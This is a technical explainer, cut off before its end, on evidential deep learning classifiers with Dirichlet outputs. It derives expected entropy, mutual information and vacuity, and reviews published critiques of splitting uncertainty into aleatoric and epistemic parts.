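# Evidential deep learning with Dirichlet outputs: expected entropy, concentration-based uncertainty, and comparison across methods

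## What does a classifier with Dirichlet outputs predict that a softmax classifier does not?

Evidential deep learning is a way of building neural-network classifiers that produce both a prediction and a measure of how much support it has in a single run. A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes, such as cat, dog or fox. An ordinary neural classifier ends in the softmax function, which turns the network's K raw outputs (the logits, z_1 to z_K) into K positive numbers that add up to 1, which people interpret as class probabilities. An evidential classifier instead outputs the K parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all the probability vectors that a softmax could produce.

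A softmax classifier with three classes can return (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in two very different situations. In the first, the photograph is badly blurred, and the training set held thousands of equally blurred ones, a third of them cats, a third dogs and a third foxes. The estimate is then well founded, and another thousand blurred photographs would not change it. In the second, the photograph shows a teapot, the training set held nothing like it, and the three logits happened to come out equal. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), gives a two-class version, in which a probability of one half for each class fits both a point where two clusters of data overlap and a point whose class the model has no basis for choosing.

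Softmax classifiers often give one class a high probability even when the input is unfamiliar. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) fed LeNet, an early image network, a handwritten 1 rotated by increasing angles. The network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers.

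### Two kinds of uncertainty

The blurred photograph and the teapot illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is much older than neural networks. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict the flip with better than even odds. Someone who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

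Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the input features. Two classes may overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. The second measurement then removes uncertainty that no amount of data with only the first could remove.

The distinction matters when a system can decline to answer or collect more labels, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out is often possible. Labelling more photographs would help with the teapot but not with the blur. If a system must answer now, Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that only the overall probabilities bear on which answer is best. Many Bayesians reasonably conclude from this that a single distribution is enough.

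Shannon entropy is the usual way to put a number on the uncertainty in one probability vector p:

H(p) = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A vector that puts probability 1 on a single class has entropy 0, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has entropy 0.39, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has entropy ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum for three classes. Entropy depends only on the vector, so it can't distinguish the blur from the teapot, which both have entropy 1.10. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) make this their main criticism of methods that train a softmax classifier to give high-entropy outputs on strange inputs. After such training, a high entropy could still come from an ordinary input in a region where classes overlap.

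### The Dirichlet distribution

One solution is to predict a distribution over probability vectors, called a second-order distribution because it assigns probabilities to probabilities. With three classes, every vector (p_1, p_2, p_3) corresponds to a point in a triangle, the probability simplex. The corners represent certainty about one class, and the centre represents (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A softmax classifier outputs one point in the triangle, whereas a second-order distribution spreads probability over the whole triangle.

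The Dirichlet is the most common choice for classification. It has K positive parameters, the concentration parameters α_1 to α_K, and its density at the vector p is

Dir(p | α) = [Γ(α_0) / (Γ(α_1) · … · Γ(α_K))] · p_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers (Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole n), and the bracket only serves to make the total probability equal 1. The sum α_0 = α_1 + … + α_K is the total concentration; other names for it in the literature are precision and Dirichlet strength. The mean and the variance have simple forms:

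mean of p_k = α_k / α_0

variance of p_k = m_k (1 − m_k) / (α_0 + 1), where m_k = α_k / α_0

The proportions among the parameters thus fix the mean, and for a given mean the total alone fixes the spread. Three examples with K = 3 show the range:

| Concentration parameters | α_0 | Mean | Standard deviation of p_1 | Probability that p_1 exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.24 | 1% |
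| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.085 | practically 0 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 30 | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) | 0.045 | 80% |

With (1, 1, 1) every exponent in the density is zero, so the density is 2 everywhere in the triangle. This is the flat Dirichlet, under which all probability vectors are equally likely. With (10, 10, 10) the density peaks at about 24 in the centre and falls to zero at the edges. With (28, 1, 1) the density is 812 · p_1^27, which is 812 at the corner for class 1 and negligible at the centre.

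The first two rows, the teapot and the blur, have the same mean. The parameters (10, 10, 10) represent good evidence that the three classes are about equally probable, while (1, 1, 1) represents no evidence about their probabilities. A softmax output corresponds to the mean column alone. A probability vector over K classes has K − 1 free numbers, since the last follows from the others, and a Dirichlet has K. The extra number is the total concentration, so whatever an evidential classifier adds to a softmax classifier must come through it.

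Parameters below 1 are also allowed. They concentrate the density near the edges and corners of the triangle, which would represent near-certainty that the answer is clear-cut, without indicating which answer it is. The standard evidential set-up excludes these shapes by keeping every parameter at 1 or above.

### Why the parameters look like counts

Bayes' rule lets us interpret the concentration parameters as numbers of observations. Suppose a bag holds balls of K colours in unknown proportions p, and a Dirichlet with parameters α describes what we initially know about p. The probability of drawing a ball of colour k is p_k, so after such a draw Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by p_k. This raises the exponent of p_k by one, which gives another Dirichlet with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. After N_k draws of each colour k, with replacement, the parameters are α_k + N_k. Because the updated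 distribution is also a Dirichlet, the Dirichlet is called the conjugate prior of the categorical distribution, which is the distribution of a single draw.

If we start from the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1), nine draws of each colour give (10, 10, 10), and 27 draws of colour 1 give (28, 1, 1). Both Dirichlets have α_0 = 30, which is the 27 draws plus 3 from the starting point. The starting point acts like one imaginary ball of each colour, which is why the mean for colour 1 in the second bag is 28/30 and not 1. With more draws, the imaginary balls matter less and the density narrows around the true proportions.

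A classifier almost never has such counts, because it rarely receives exactly the same photograph twice. An evidential network instead outputs pseudo-counts, e_1 to e_K, which the literature calls evidence. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) remark in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* that "observation" might have been a better word, since this evidence is unrelated to the "model evidence" of Bayesian statistics. Treating these outputs as counts is only an interpretation, because nothing in the architecture forces e_k to grow with the number of similar training examples, and the size of the outputs depends on the training loss.

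### What changes in the network

Very little changes in the architecture. Sensoy and colleagues remove the softmax and put in its place an activation function g that cannot return a negative number. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The network computes logits z_1 to z_K as before.
2. The evidence for class k is e_k = g(z_k).
3. The concentration parameters are α_k = e_k + 1, so that zero evidence for every class gives the flat Dirichlet.
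4. The predicted probability of class k is the mean, α_k / α_0, and the predicted class is the one with the largest α_k.

The mean is the right quantity for step 4 because averaging the class probabilities over the whole Dirichlet gives exactly α_k / α_0. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) derives the method in this Bayesian order, starting with a categorical likelihood and its Dirichlet prior and ending with a closed-form predictive distribution. All the uncertainty scores of an evidential classifier are also formulas in α, so one forward pass through one network gives both the prediction and the scores.

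The choice of g strongly affects the evidence and the predicted probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With logits (3.3, −1, −2), ReLU gives evidence (3.3, 0, 0), a total concentration of 6.3 and a probability of 0.68 for class 1. From the same logits, the exponential function gives evidence of about (27.1, 0.4, 0.1), a total of 30.6 and a probability of 0.92. An ordinary softmax would give 0.98. A network would learn different logits if trained with a different function, but the example shows that an evidence value means little on its own. A practical defect of ReLU is that when all the logits for a training example are negative, all the evidence is zero and the example has no influence on the weights through the data-fitting part of the loss. Gao and colleagues report that most researchers now prefer the exponential or Softplus, a smooth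 variant of ReLU.

The added 1 is also a convention. It is equivalent to a prior of K imaginary observations, one per class. Gao and colleagues note that the underlying theory does not require this prior weight and that at least one later variant treats it as tunable.

Malinin and Gales use a slightly different parameterisation, α_k = exp(z_k) with nothing added, which makes the relation to softmax exact. The mean α_k / α_0 is then the softmax formula, so one can regard any softmax classifier as a Dirichlet network that reports only its mean. Adding the same constant to all the logits multiplies every α_k by the same factor and leaves the mean unchanged. For example, logits of (0, 0, 0) give concentrations of (1, 1, 1) and logits of (2.303, 2.303, 2.303) give (10, 10, 10), but softmax assigns each class a probability of one third in both cases. Standard cross-entropy training scores only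 the predicted probabilities, so it leaves the total concentration undetermined, and Malinin and Gales had to change the loss function as well as the output.

### Where the approach came from

Two groups published the idea in 2018, from different starting points. Sensoy and colleagues, whose paper's title gave the field its name, started from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, in which one can assign belief to a set of possible answers as well as to a single answer. Assigning all belief to the complete set expresses total ignorance. Subjective logic, a later formalism, maps each assignment of belief to a Dirichlet distribution, with total ignorance mapped to the flat one. Vacuity, the best-known epistemic score for these models, comes from the belief that remains on the complete set.

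Malinin and Gales started from Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over the network's weights. Each setting of the weights gives one probability vector for an input, so the distribution over weights implies a distribution over the simplex. Ideally, these vectors are close together for inputs like the training data and spread out for inputs far from it, but for large networks it is hard to choose priors and approximations that make this happen. Their Prior Network instead outputs a distribution over the simplex directly. They wanted this distribution to peak at a corner for a confident prediction, peak at the centre for an ambiguous input, and be a flat Dirichlet for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a kind absent from the training data.

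A Prior Network has one fixed set of weights, so the spread of its Dirichlet does not come from uncertainty about the weights. Malinin and Gales called this spread distributional uncertainty and kept "model uncertainty" for the weights. Most later authors call the evidential score epistemic without making this distinction.

Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the desired behaviour with measurements of three iris species. For a flower in a region without training data, a Prior Network gave a nearly flat Dirichlet, while 50 separately trained networks still favoured two of the species. This is one test point in a small dataset, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that the usual way of training does not encourage Dirichlet networks to produce such distributions.

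### Other ways to represent the same uncertainty

The evidential classifier has several competitors, and *probly*, a software library and benchmark (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), implements most of them. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network, ten in the benchmark, from different random weights or with the data in a different random order, and treats their predictions as samples from a second-order distribution. Monte Carlo dropout gets its samples from one network by running it repeatedly on the same input, 100 times in the benchmark, and switching off a random part of its internal activations each time. Density and distance methods use the network's internal representation of an input to score how sparse the training data are in that region, or how far the input lies from the typical member of each class. Credal methods predict an unweighted set of probability vectors,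 for example all those that keep each class between the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gave it.

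## How is expected entropy computed, and what does it measure?

Expected entropy is the average Shannon entropy of the probability vectors that a Dirichlet covers, weighted by the Dirichlet density. It is the usual aleatoric uncertainty score for an evidential classifier, and Malinin and Gales call it the expected data uncertainty. If we knew the right probability vector, its entropy would measure the randomness left in the outcome. Since we don't know it, we average over the candidates.

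An ensemble approximates this average with a handful of predictions, but a Dirichlet gives an exact formula that can be derived in a few lines.

### Deriving the formula

Entropy is a sum over classes, so its average is the sum of the averages:

expected entropy = −(E[p_1 ln p_1] + … + E[p_K ln p_K])

Here E means the average over vectors p drawn from the Dirichlet. The only remaining step is to find E[p_k ln p_k] for one class k.

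Start by multiplying the Dirichlet density by p_k. As after drawing a ball of colour k, the result has the shape of a Dirichlet with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. That new Dirichlet needs its own normalising constant. Because Γ(x + 1) = x Γ(x), the new constant is α_0/α_k times the old one, and the product must therefore carry a compensating factor:

p_k · Dir(p | α) = (α_k / α_0) · Dir(p | α with α_k raised by 1)

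Averaging p_k ln p_k over the original Dirichlet thus gives α_k/α_0 times the average of ln p_k alone over the raised one.

The average of a logarithm comes from the normalising constant as well. Since the density integrates to 1,

∫ p_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1) dp = Γ(α_1) · … · Γ(α_K) / Γ(α_0)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to α_k. On the left this puts a factor ln p_k inside the integral. Dividing both sides by the right-hand side then turns the left into E[ln p_k] and the right into the derivative of a logarithm:

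E[ln p_k] = ψ(α_k) − ψ(α_0)

The function ψ, digamma, is the derivative of ln Γ. In the raised Dirichlet both α_k and α_0 are larger by one, so the average there is ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1). Putting the pieces together,

expected entropy = −Σ_k (α_k / α_0) · [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)]

In the appendix of Ulmer and colleagues, which gives the same derivation, the line after the step that raises the exponent still has α_k − 1 where it should have α_k. Their final formula is correct. Later evidential methods use it unchanged, including those in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) and *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024).

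The digamma function satisfies ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, so for whole numbers m and n, ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1) = H_n − H_m, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number. This makes it possible to check small cases by hand using fractions.

### Total uncertainty and mutual information

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean vector m, where m_k = α_k/α_0. An ordinary softmax classifier with the same prediction would have this entropy. It is never smaller than expected entropy, and the gap between them is the mutual information between the label and the probability vector:

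total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information

Substituting the formula above gives the mutual information of a Dirichlet in closed form:

mutual information = Σ_k m_k · [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1) − ln m_k]

Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of the drawn vectors from their mean. It is also the average information about p that we would gain from one more label for the same input. In the bag of coloured balls, drawing colour 1 changes (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and raises the estimated probability of that colour from 0.33 to 0.50. The same draw changes (10, 10, 10) to (11, 10, 10) and raises the estimate only from 0.333 to 0.355. The label is much more informative in the first case, so mutual information is higher.

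For this reason, mutual information became the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, and expected entropy the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is still standard in active learning (choosing which examples to label next), selective prediction (declining to answer when unsure) and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

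### Three worked cases

The flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) has three equal terms, each with weight 1/3, so its expected entropy is H_3 − H_1 = 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 0.833.

For (10, 10, 10) the three terms are again equal, so expected entropy is H_30 − H_10 = 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/30 = 1.066.

For (28, 1, 1), class 1 contributes (28/30) × (1/29 + 1/30) = 0.063, and classes 2 and 3 each contribute (1/30) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) = 0.100. The expected entropy is the sum of the three contributions, 0.263.

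| Concentration parameters | Total uncertainty | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), no evidence | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (10, 10, 10), ambiguous | 1.099 | 1.066 | 0.033 |
| (28, 1, 1), clear | 0.291 | 0.263 | 0.028 |

All values are in nats, each rounded separately. Total uncertainty is the same for the first two rows because they have the same mean. Mutual information differs between them by a factor of eight but is nearly equal for the last two rows, which have the same total concentration. An approximation in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains why. Expanding the entropy to second order around the mean vector makes mutual information roughly half the sum of the class variances, each divided by its class mean. With the Dirichlet variances this comes to (K − 1) / (2(α_0 + 1)), which doesn't depend on the mean. It gives 0.25 for the flat Dirichlet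 and 0.032 for the other two.

### Expected entropy rises with evidence

In the first two rows, the teapot has a lower expected entropy (0.833) than the blurred photograph (1.066). Someone who read expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that the teapot's outcome is less random than the photograph's, but the model has no information about how random the teapot's outcome is.

For a fixed mean that gives more than one class a positive probability, expected entropy rises with α_0 towards the entropy of the mean. With three equal parameters, it is 0.833 at (1, 1, 1), 0.950 at (2, 2, 2), 1.035 at (5, 5, 5) and 1.095 at (100, 100, 100), and its limit is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet is below the entropy of their mean. As α_0 grows, the vectors concentrate around the mean and the gap shrinks to zero.

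However, 0.833 is a high score, equal to 76% of the total uncertainty of an input with no evidence, and this share grows with the number of classes. For a flat Dirichlet over K classes, expected entropy is H_K − 1, which is 84% of the total for ten classes and 94% for a thousand. The mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, never exceeds 0.423 nats for a flat Dirichlet, however many classes there are. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the smaller part of the total even when there is no evidence.

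The score of 0.833 is the average entropy over many bags whose colour proportions are chosen uniformly from the triangle, with a standard deviation of 0.20. This average describes any single bag poorly, because one bag's entropy can be anywhere between 0 and 1.099. Further draws can move the score in either direction. If a bag has only one colour, 27 draws give (28, 1, 1) and the score falls to 0.263, then approaches 0 with more draws. If the colours are evenly mixed, the score rises towards 1.099.

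### The case against the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, made the main criticism. They accept that the identity is mathematically correct but deny that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that expected entropy is the learner's current estimate of the true aleatoric uncertainty, and neither a lower nor an upper bound on it. That estimate depends on the learner's epistemic uncertainty, as the bags above show, so the aleatoric score can't be interpreted separately from the epistemic one.

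Wimmer and colleagues test mutual information against a list of properties that an epistemic measure should have. One property is that the measure should be largest for the uniform second-order distribution, which represents complete ignorance. With two classes, the uniform distribution has a mutual information of 0.28 bits and an expected entropy of 0.72 bits (0.193 and 0.500 nats by the closed form). Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a distribution that puts half its weight on "certainly class 1" and half on "certainly class 2". That distribution treats the outcome as deterministic, so it does not represent complete ignorance. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

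A Dirichlet network's mutual information can exceed that of the flat Dirichlet when its parameters fall below 1, as the exponential parameterisation of Malinin and Gales allows. For example, the output (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.844, over three times that of the flat Dirichlet, because its density is concentrated near the corners of the simplex. The standard set-up doesn't allow parameters below 1, so this case cannot arise there.

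Wimmer and colleagues argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a distribution shifts without changing its spread. They report that mutual information doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, when a uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7] moves to [0.45, 0.85]. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so mutual information does violate this property, but it increases by only about a tenth.

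Mutual information cannot fall when a distribution spreads out around the same mean, because the entropy of the mean stays the same while the average entropy, by concavity, cannot rise. They also state that it can fall, but their example compares distributions with different means, 0.7 and 0.5. The two-point distribution above is a spread-out version of the uniform one, so no measure can rank the uniform distribution highest and also rise strictly with every such spread. Part of the list is therefore inconsistent with itself.

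The objection to adding the two parts together seems to me harder to answer. 

Wimmer and colleagues argue that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data are observed. If the two measures share a scale, their difference is then zero, even though the true aleatoric uncertainty could have any value. The difference could therefore be at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

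Their experiments support the same conclusion, though they used ensembles and a Bayesian approximation instead of evidential networks. They trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images and expected the aleatoric score to approach its true value from below. In three of four cases, it started high and fell as the training set grew. This is unsurprising given the closed form, by which 84% of the total uncertainty of a flat Dirichlet over ten classes is already aleatoric.

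### Replies and replacements

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that expected entropy estimates the entropy that would remain after infinitely many observations, and that mutual information estimates how much those observations would reduce entropy. Under suitable assumptions, both are the best available estimates as measured by squared error, but they can still be far off. Starting from the flat Dirichlet, the long-run reduction is 1.099 nats for a bag of one colour and 0 for an evenly mixed bag, but mutual information is 0.265 nats in both cases.

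In simple models where exact Bayesian updating was possible, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty at small sample sizes. It was closer to the information that the next observation gives about the model's parameters, which would explain why it works well for choosing which example to label next, where only the next step matters. They recommend dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and deriving uncertainty from a decision, its loss function and a stated way of collecting data.

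How data is collected matters more than the textbook definition suggests. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training inputs have x = 0 and fair coin flips as labels, while a hidden bit fixes the label at x = 1. For a query at x = 1, mutual information is ln 2 and expected entropy is 0, however many examples are collected at x = 0. A single label at x = 1 would remove this uncertainty. Mutual information therefore can't be identical to "the part that more training data removes". Young acknowledges that *some* data removes it, but then reducibility depends on which inputs one can get labels for, as is ordinarily the case for OOD inputs.

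Even with the right data, reading the identity's terms as aleatoric and epistemic assumes a model family that can represent the true process, though the identity itself holds for any approximation (*Position*, 2026). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) starts from a loss function and splits the expected loss into average entropy, disagreement between predictions, and a "grounding" term for the distance between model and reality. The first two terms can be computed from the model's outputs alone, but the grounding term also depends on the true process, and neither expected entropy nor mutual information includes it.

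They respond to Wimmer and colleagues that the measures follow from the loss, so researchers need not argue over lists of properties. Logarithmic loss yields the entropy split, and squared error on the class probabilities yields a variance split. However, matching the formula to the loss doesn't improve the aleatoric estimate when evidence is scarce.

Variance is the most popular replacement. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class separately, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the same split on the ground that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues listed. For class k it reads

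m_k (1 − m_k) = E[p_k (1 − p_k)] + variance of p_k

with the first term on the right as the aleatoric part. Variance does not change when a distribution shifts, so it removes that complaint. It doesn't remove the complaint about ignorance, since with two classes the variance is 1/12 for the uniform distribution and 1/4 for the two-point one. Nor does it change much for a Dirichlet. The epistemic share is 1/(α_0 + 1) for every class, so a flat Dirichlet over three classes comes out as 75% aleatoric, against 76% with entropy.

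In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) derive nine entropy-based measures, which differ in which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown true model. One of them replaces mutual information with the average divergence between two independently drawn probability vectors. For a Dirichlet, the digamma terms cancel and leave exactly (K − 1)/α_0, which is 0.667 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.067 for both of the other examples. This is proportional to vacuity, which the next section covers. The aleatoric term in this variant is still expected entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues regard it as the best approximation for a given second-order distribution, but agree that it does not provide a bound.

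Other papers keep the standard split for practical reasons. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of mutual information but uses it because it is widespread, has a clear foundation and has worked in active learning and OOD detection. These are fair reasons to rank inputs by mutual information, but they don't support interpreting expected entropy as the amount of noise in the data. That interpretation is safe only when α_0 is large and the second-order distribution is trustworthy.

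### Computing the scores

The digamma formula gives entropy in nats, because digamma is the derivative of a natural logarithm. Wimmer and colleagues and many others report bits, which equal nats divided by ln 2 (0.693). Mixing the two units gives wrong values that can look plausible. For the flat Dirichlet, subtracting an expected entropy of 0.833 nats from a total of 1.585 bits gives 0.752, almost three times the correct mutual information of 0.265 nats.

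Digamma should come from a numerical library such as SciPy or PyTorch, because finite differences of the log-gamma function lose precision. Its arguments must be computed from the concentration parameters, not the evidence. In the standard set-up α_k = e_k + 1, so the term for class k contains ψ(e_k + 2). Using e_k in place of α_k can go unnoticed because the error is sometimes small. Evidence of (9, 9, 9) then gives an expected entropy of 1.062 instead of 1.066, but (27, 0, 0) gives 0 instead of 0.263.

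Large outputs also cause numerical errors. With an exponential activation, a logit of 14 already gives a concentration above one million. Mutual information is then about one millionth of a nat, and because it is computed as the difference between two nearly equal numbers, its single-precision value has a noticeable relative error. Double precision or the approximation (K − 1)/(2(α_0 + 1)) avoids this. In single precision, the exponential overflows for logits above about 88.7.

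Random sampling is a good independent test. The average entropy of 100,000 vectors drawn from the flat Dirichlet should be within about 0.001 of 0.833. Mutual information needs more care with few samples. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the estimate from a finite set of independent predictions is too low on average. With ten draws from the flat Dirichlet, it averages about 0.24 instead of 0.265, and the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of draws.

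## How is epistemic uncertainty read from the concentration parameters?

Several epistemic scores can be computed from a Dirichlet, including mutual information, but most evidential classifiers report vacuity, the number of classes divided by the total concentration, K/α_0. Hofman and colleagues use vacuity as the epistemic score for evidential deep learning in their 2026 benchmark. Unlike mutual information, it can be computed without digamma functions. In the standard set-up, it equals 1 for the flat Dirichlet and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

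### Where vacuity comes from

In subjective logic, an "opinion" divides one unit of belief into K + 1 shares. Each class k gets a belief mass b_k, and the remaining share u goes to the whole set of classes. It stands for the belief that the answer is one of them, without any indication of which. No share is negative, and

b_1 + … + b_K + u = 1

Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, glosses u as "vacuity of evidence". Sensoy and colleagues calculate the shares from the network's evidence:

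b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S

Here S denotes α_0, the sum of e_k + 1 over all K classes. The shares add up to 1 because S is the total evidence plus K.

In their ten-class example, the belief in the first class is 0.8 and in each of the others is 0. That leaves u = 0.2, so S = 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The opinion therefore corresponds to the Dirichlet with parameters (41, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

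Subjective logic turns an opinion into a prediction by dividing u among the classes in proportion to base rates a_k, the class probabilities before any evidence. The predicted probability of class k is b_k + a_k u. With equal base rates of 1/10, the first class gets 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, which is the Dirichlet mean 41/50.

Base rates need not be equal. In one of Jøsang's two-outcome examples, belief is 0.4, disbelief is 0.2, u is 0.4 and the base rate is 0.9, so the predicted probability is 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, it would be 0.60. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022), in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, point out that equal base rates would give every new hospital patient a 50% chance of having a particular infection. Evidential classifiers still usually set a_k = 1/K, even when some classes are much rarer than others.

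### The prior weight

The K in K/S comes from the convention of adding 1 to each class's evidence. Gao and colleagues give the general mapping from evidence to a Dirichlet:

α_k = e_k + a_k W and u = W / (total evidence + W)

where W, the prior weight, can be any positive number and says how many observations the base rates are worth. The standard set-up has W = K. The choice matters a lot. Here is the same evidence, 40 for one class out of ten, under four prior weights:

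| Prior weight W | Vacuity | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.820 |
| 8 | 0.167 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.978 |

A vacuity of 0.2 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing W. Sources differ even on subjective logic's default. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) gives W = K, while *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2020) gives W = 2. These defaults are the same when there are two outcomes, the usual starting case in subjective logic.

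With more than two outcomes, each convention has a drawback. If W = 2 and there are three outcomes, zero evidence gives the Dirichlet (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), which is not flat. If W = K, predictions respond slowly to evidence when K is large. Jøsang and colleagues give the example of 100 possible events, where one has happened 100 times and the others have never happened. With W = 100, the predicted probability of that event is 101/200, or about one half, which they call highly counter-intuitive.

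The number follows from the flat prior, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Under a flat Dirichlet over 100 colours, the probability that a given colour fills more than half the bag is 1 in 2^99, and a hundred draws of that colour have to outweigh this. The objection is also weaker for a neural network than for a bag of balls, because a network's evidence is not a count. A network with W = 100 can learn to output evidence of 10,000 where it would otherwise have output 100.

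Jøsang and colleagues propose a prior weight that starts at K and shrinks quickly towards 2 as evidence arrives:

W = (K + 2KE) / (1 + KE), where E is the total evidence

In the example with 100 events, W is then 2.01 and the predicted probability is 0.98. As a side effect, the total concentration no longer grows steadily with evidence. With 100 classes, the first observation lowers it from 100 to about 4. Vacuity falls from 1 to 0.75, as it should, but the mutual information of the resulting Dirichlet rises from 0.42 to about 2.2 nats. This prior weight is therefore unsuitable for use with the other scores below.

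A simpler remedy is to tune W like any other setting. *R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) proposed this, and the same researchers developed it into Re-EDL in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*. Re-EDL adds W/K to each class's evidence instead of 1, and its vacuity is W/S instead of K/S. Using validation data, the researchers chose W/K = 0.8 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.1 for MNIST (handwritten digits), which are the rows for W = 8 and W = 1 in the table. In experiments with only a few training images per class, the best W/K ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 without an obvious pattern.

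The gain from tuning W was modest. The experiments measured how well each model's scores separated CIFAR-10 images from six other datasets, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for perfect separation. Tuning W alone raised the standard method's average from 82.3 to 83.8. Re-EDL also drops two terms from the training loss, and without them, tuning W added only 0.3 points.

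Changing W without retraining cannot change how inputs rank by vacuity. For a fixed W, vacuity depends only on the total evidence and falls as it rises, so any improvement in the ranking must come from W's effect on training. This no longer holds if W varies between inputs. *EVINET* (2025), a method for classifying nodes in graphs, learns a separate prior weight for each node to allow for classes absent from training. *Evidential Deep Active Learning for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2025) replaces the added 1 with a factor computed from the gap between the two highest prediction scores. The papers give opposite reasons for the change. In the first, a fixed W = K risks overconfidence, and in the second it makes the model too conservative. Either could be true of a particular network, since the evidence has no natural scale.

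### Other scores from the same parameters

When K and W are fixed, ranking inputs by vacuity gives the reverse of ranking them by α_0. Ulmer and colleagues list α_0 as a score, along with the largest parameter, max α_k, which resembles the common use of the highest softmax probability as a confidence measure. High values of either score mean low uncertainty. Since max α_k equals α_0 times the highest predicted probability, it depends on both the amount of evidence and how clearly that evidence favours one class.

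The variances of the class probabilities, added up over all classes, give another score. Duan, Caffo and colleagues, in *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the complete covariance matrices, one epistemic and one aleatoric, which also cover pairs of classes. For two different classes i and j, with means m_i and m_j, the epistemic entry is

covariance of p_i and p_j = −m_i m_j / (α_0 + 1)

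For a Dirichlet, the aleatoric matrix is α_0 times the epistemic matrix, so the two kinds of uncertainty always have the same pattern across classes and differ only in size.

A Dirichlet cannot represent two class probabilities that rise and fall together, because its covariances between classes are all negative. Suppose half the members of an ensemble predict that a picture shows a truck, and the other half split their probability between cat and lynx. The probabilities of cat and lynx then have a positive covariance across the ensemble. *Not Just How Much, But Where* makes the related criticism that two inputs with the same Dirichlet mean and total concentration get the same epistemic matrix, even if a sampling method's predictions would scatter very differently for them.

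Differential entropy, the last of the common scores, is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself:

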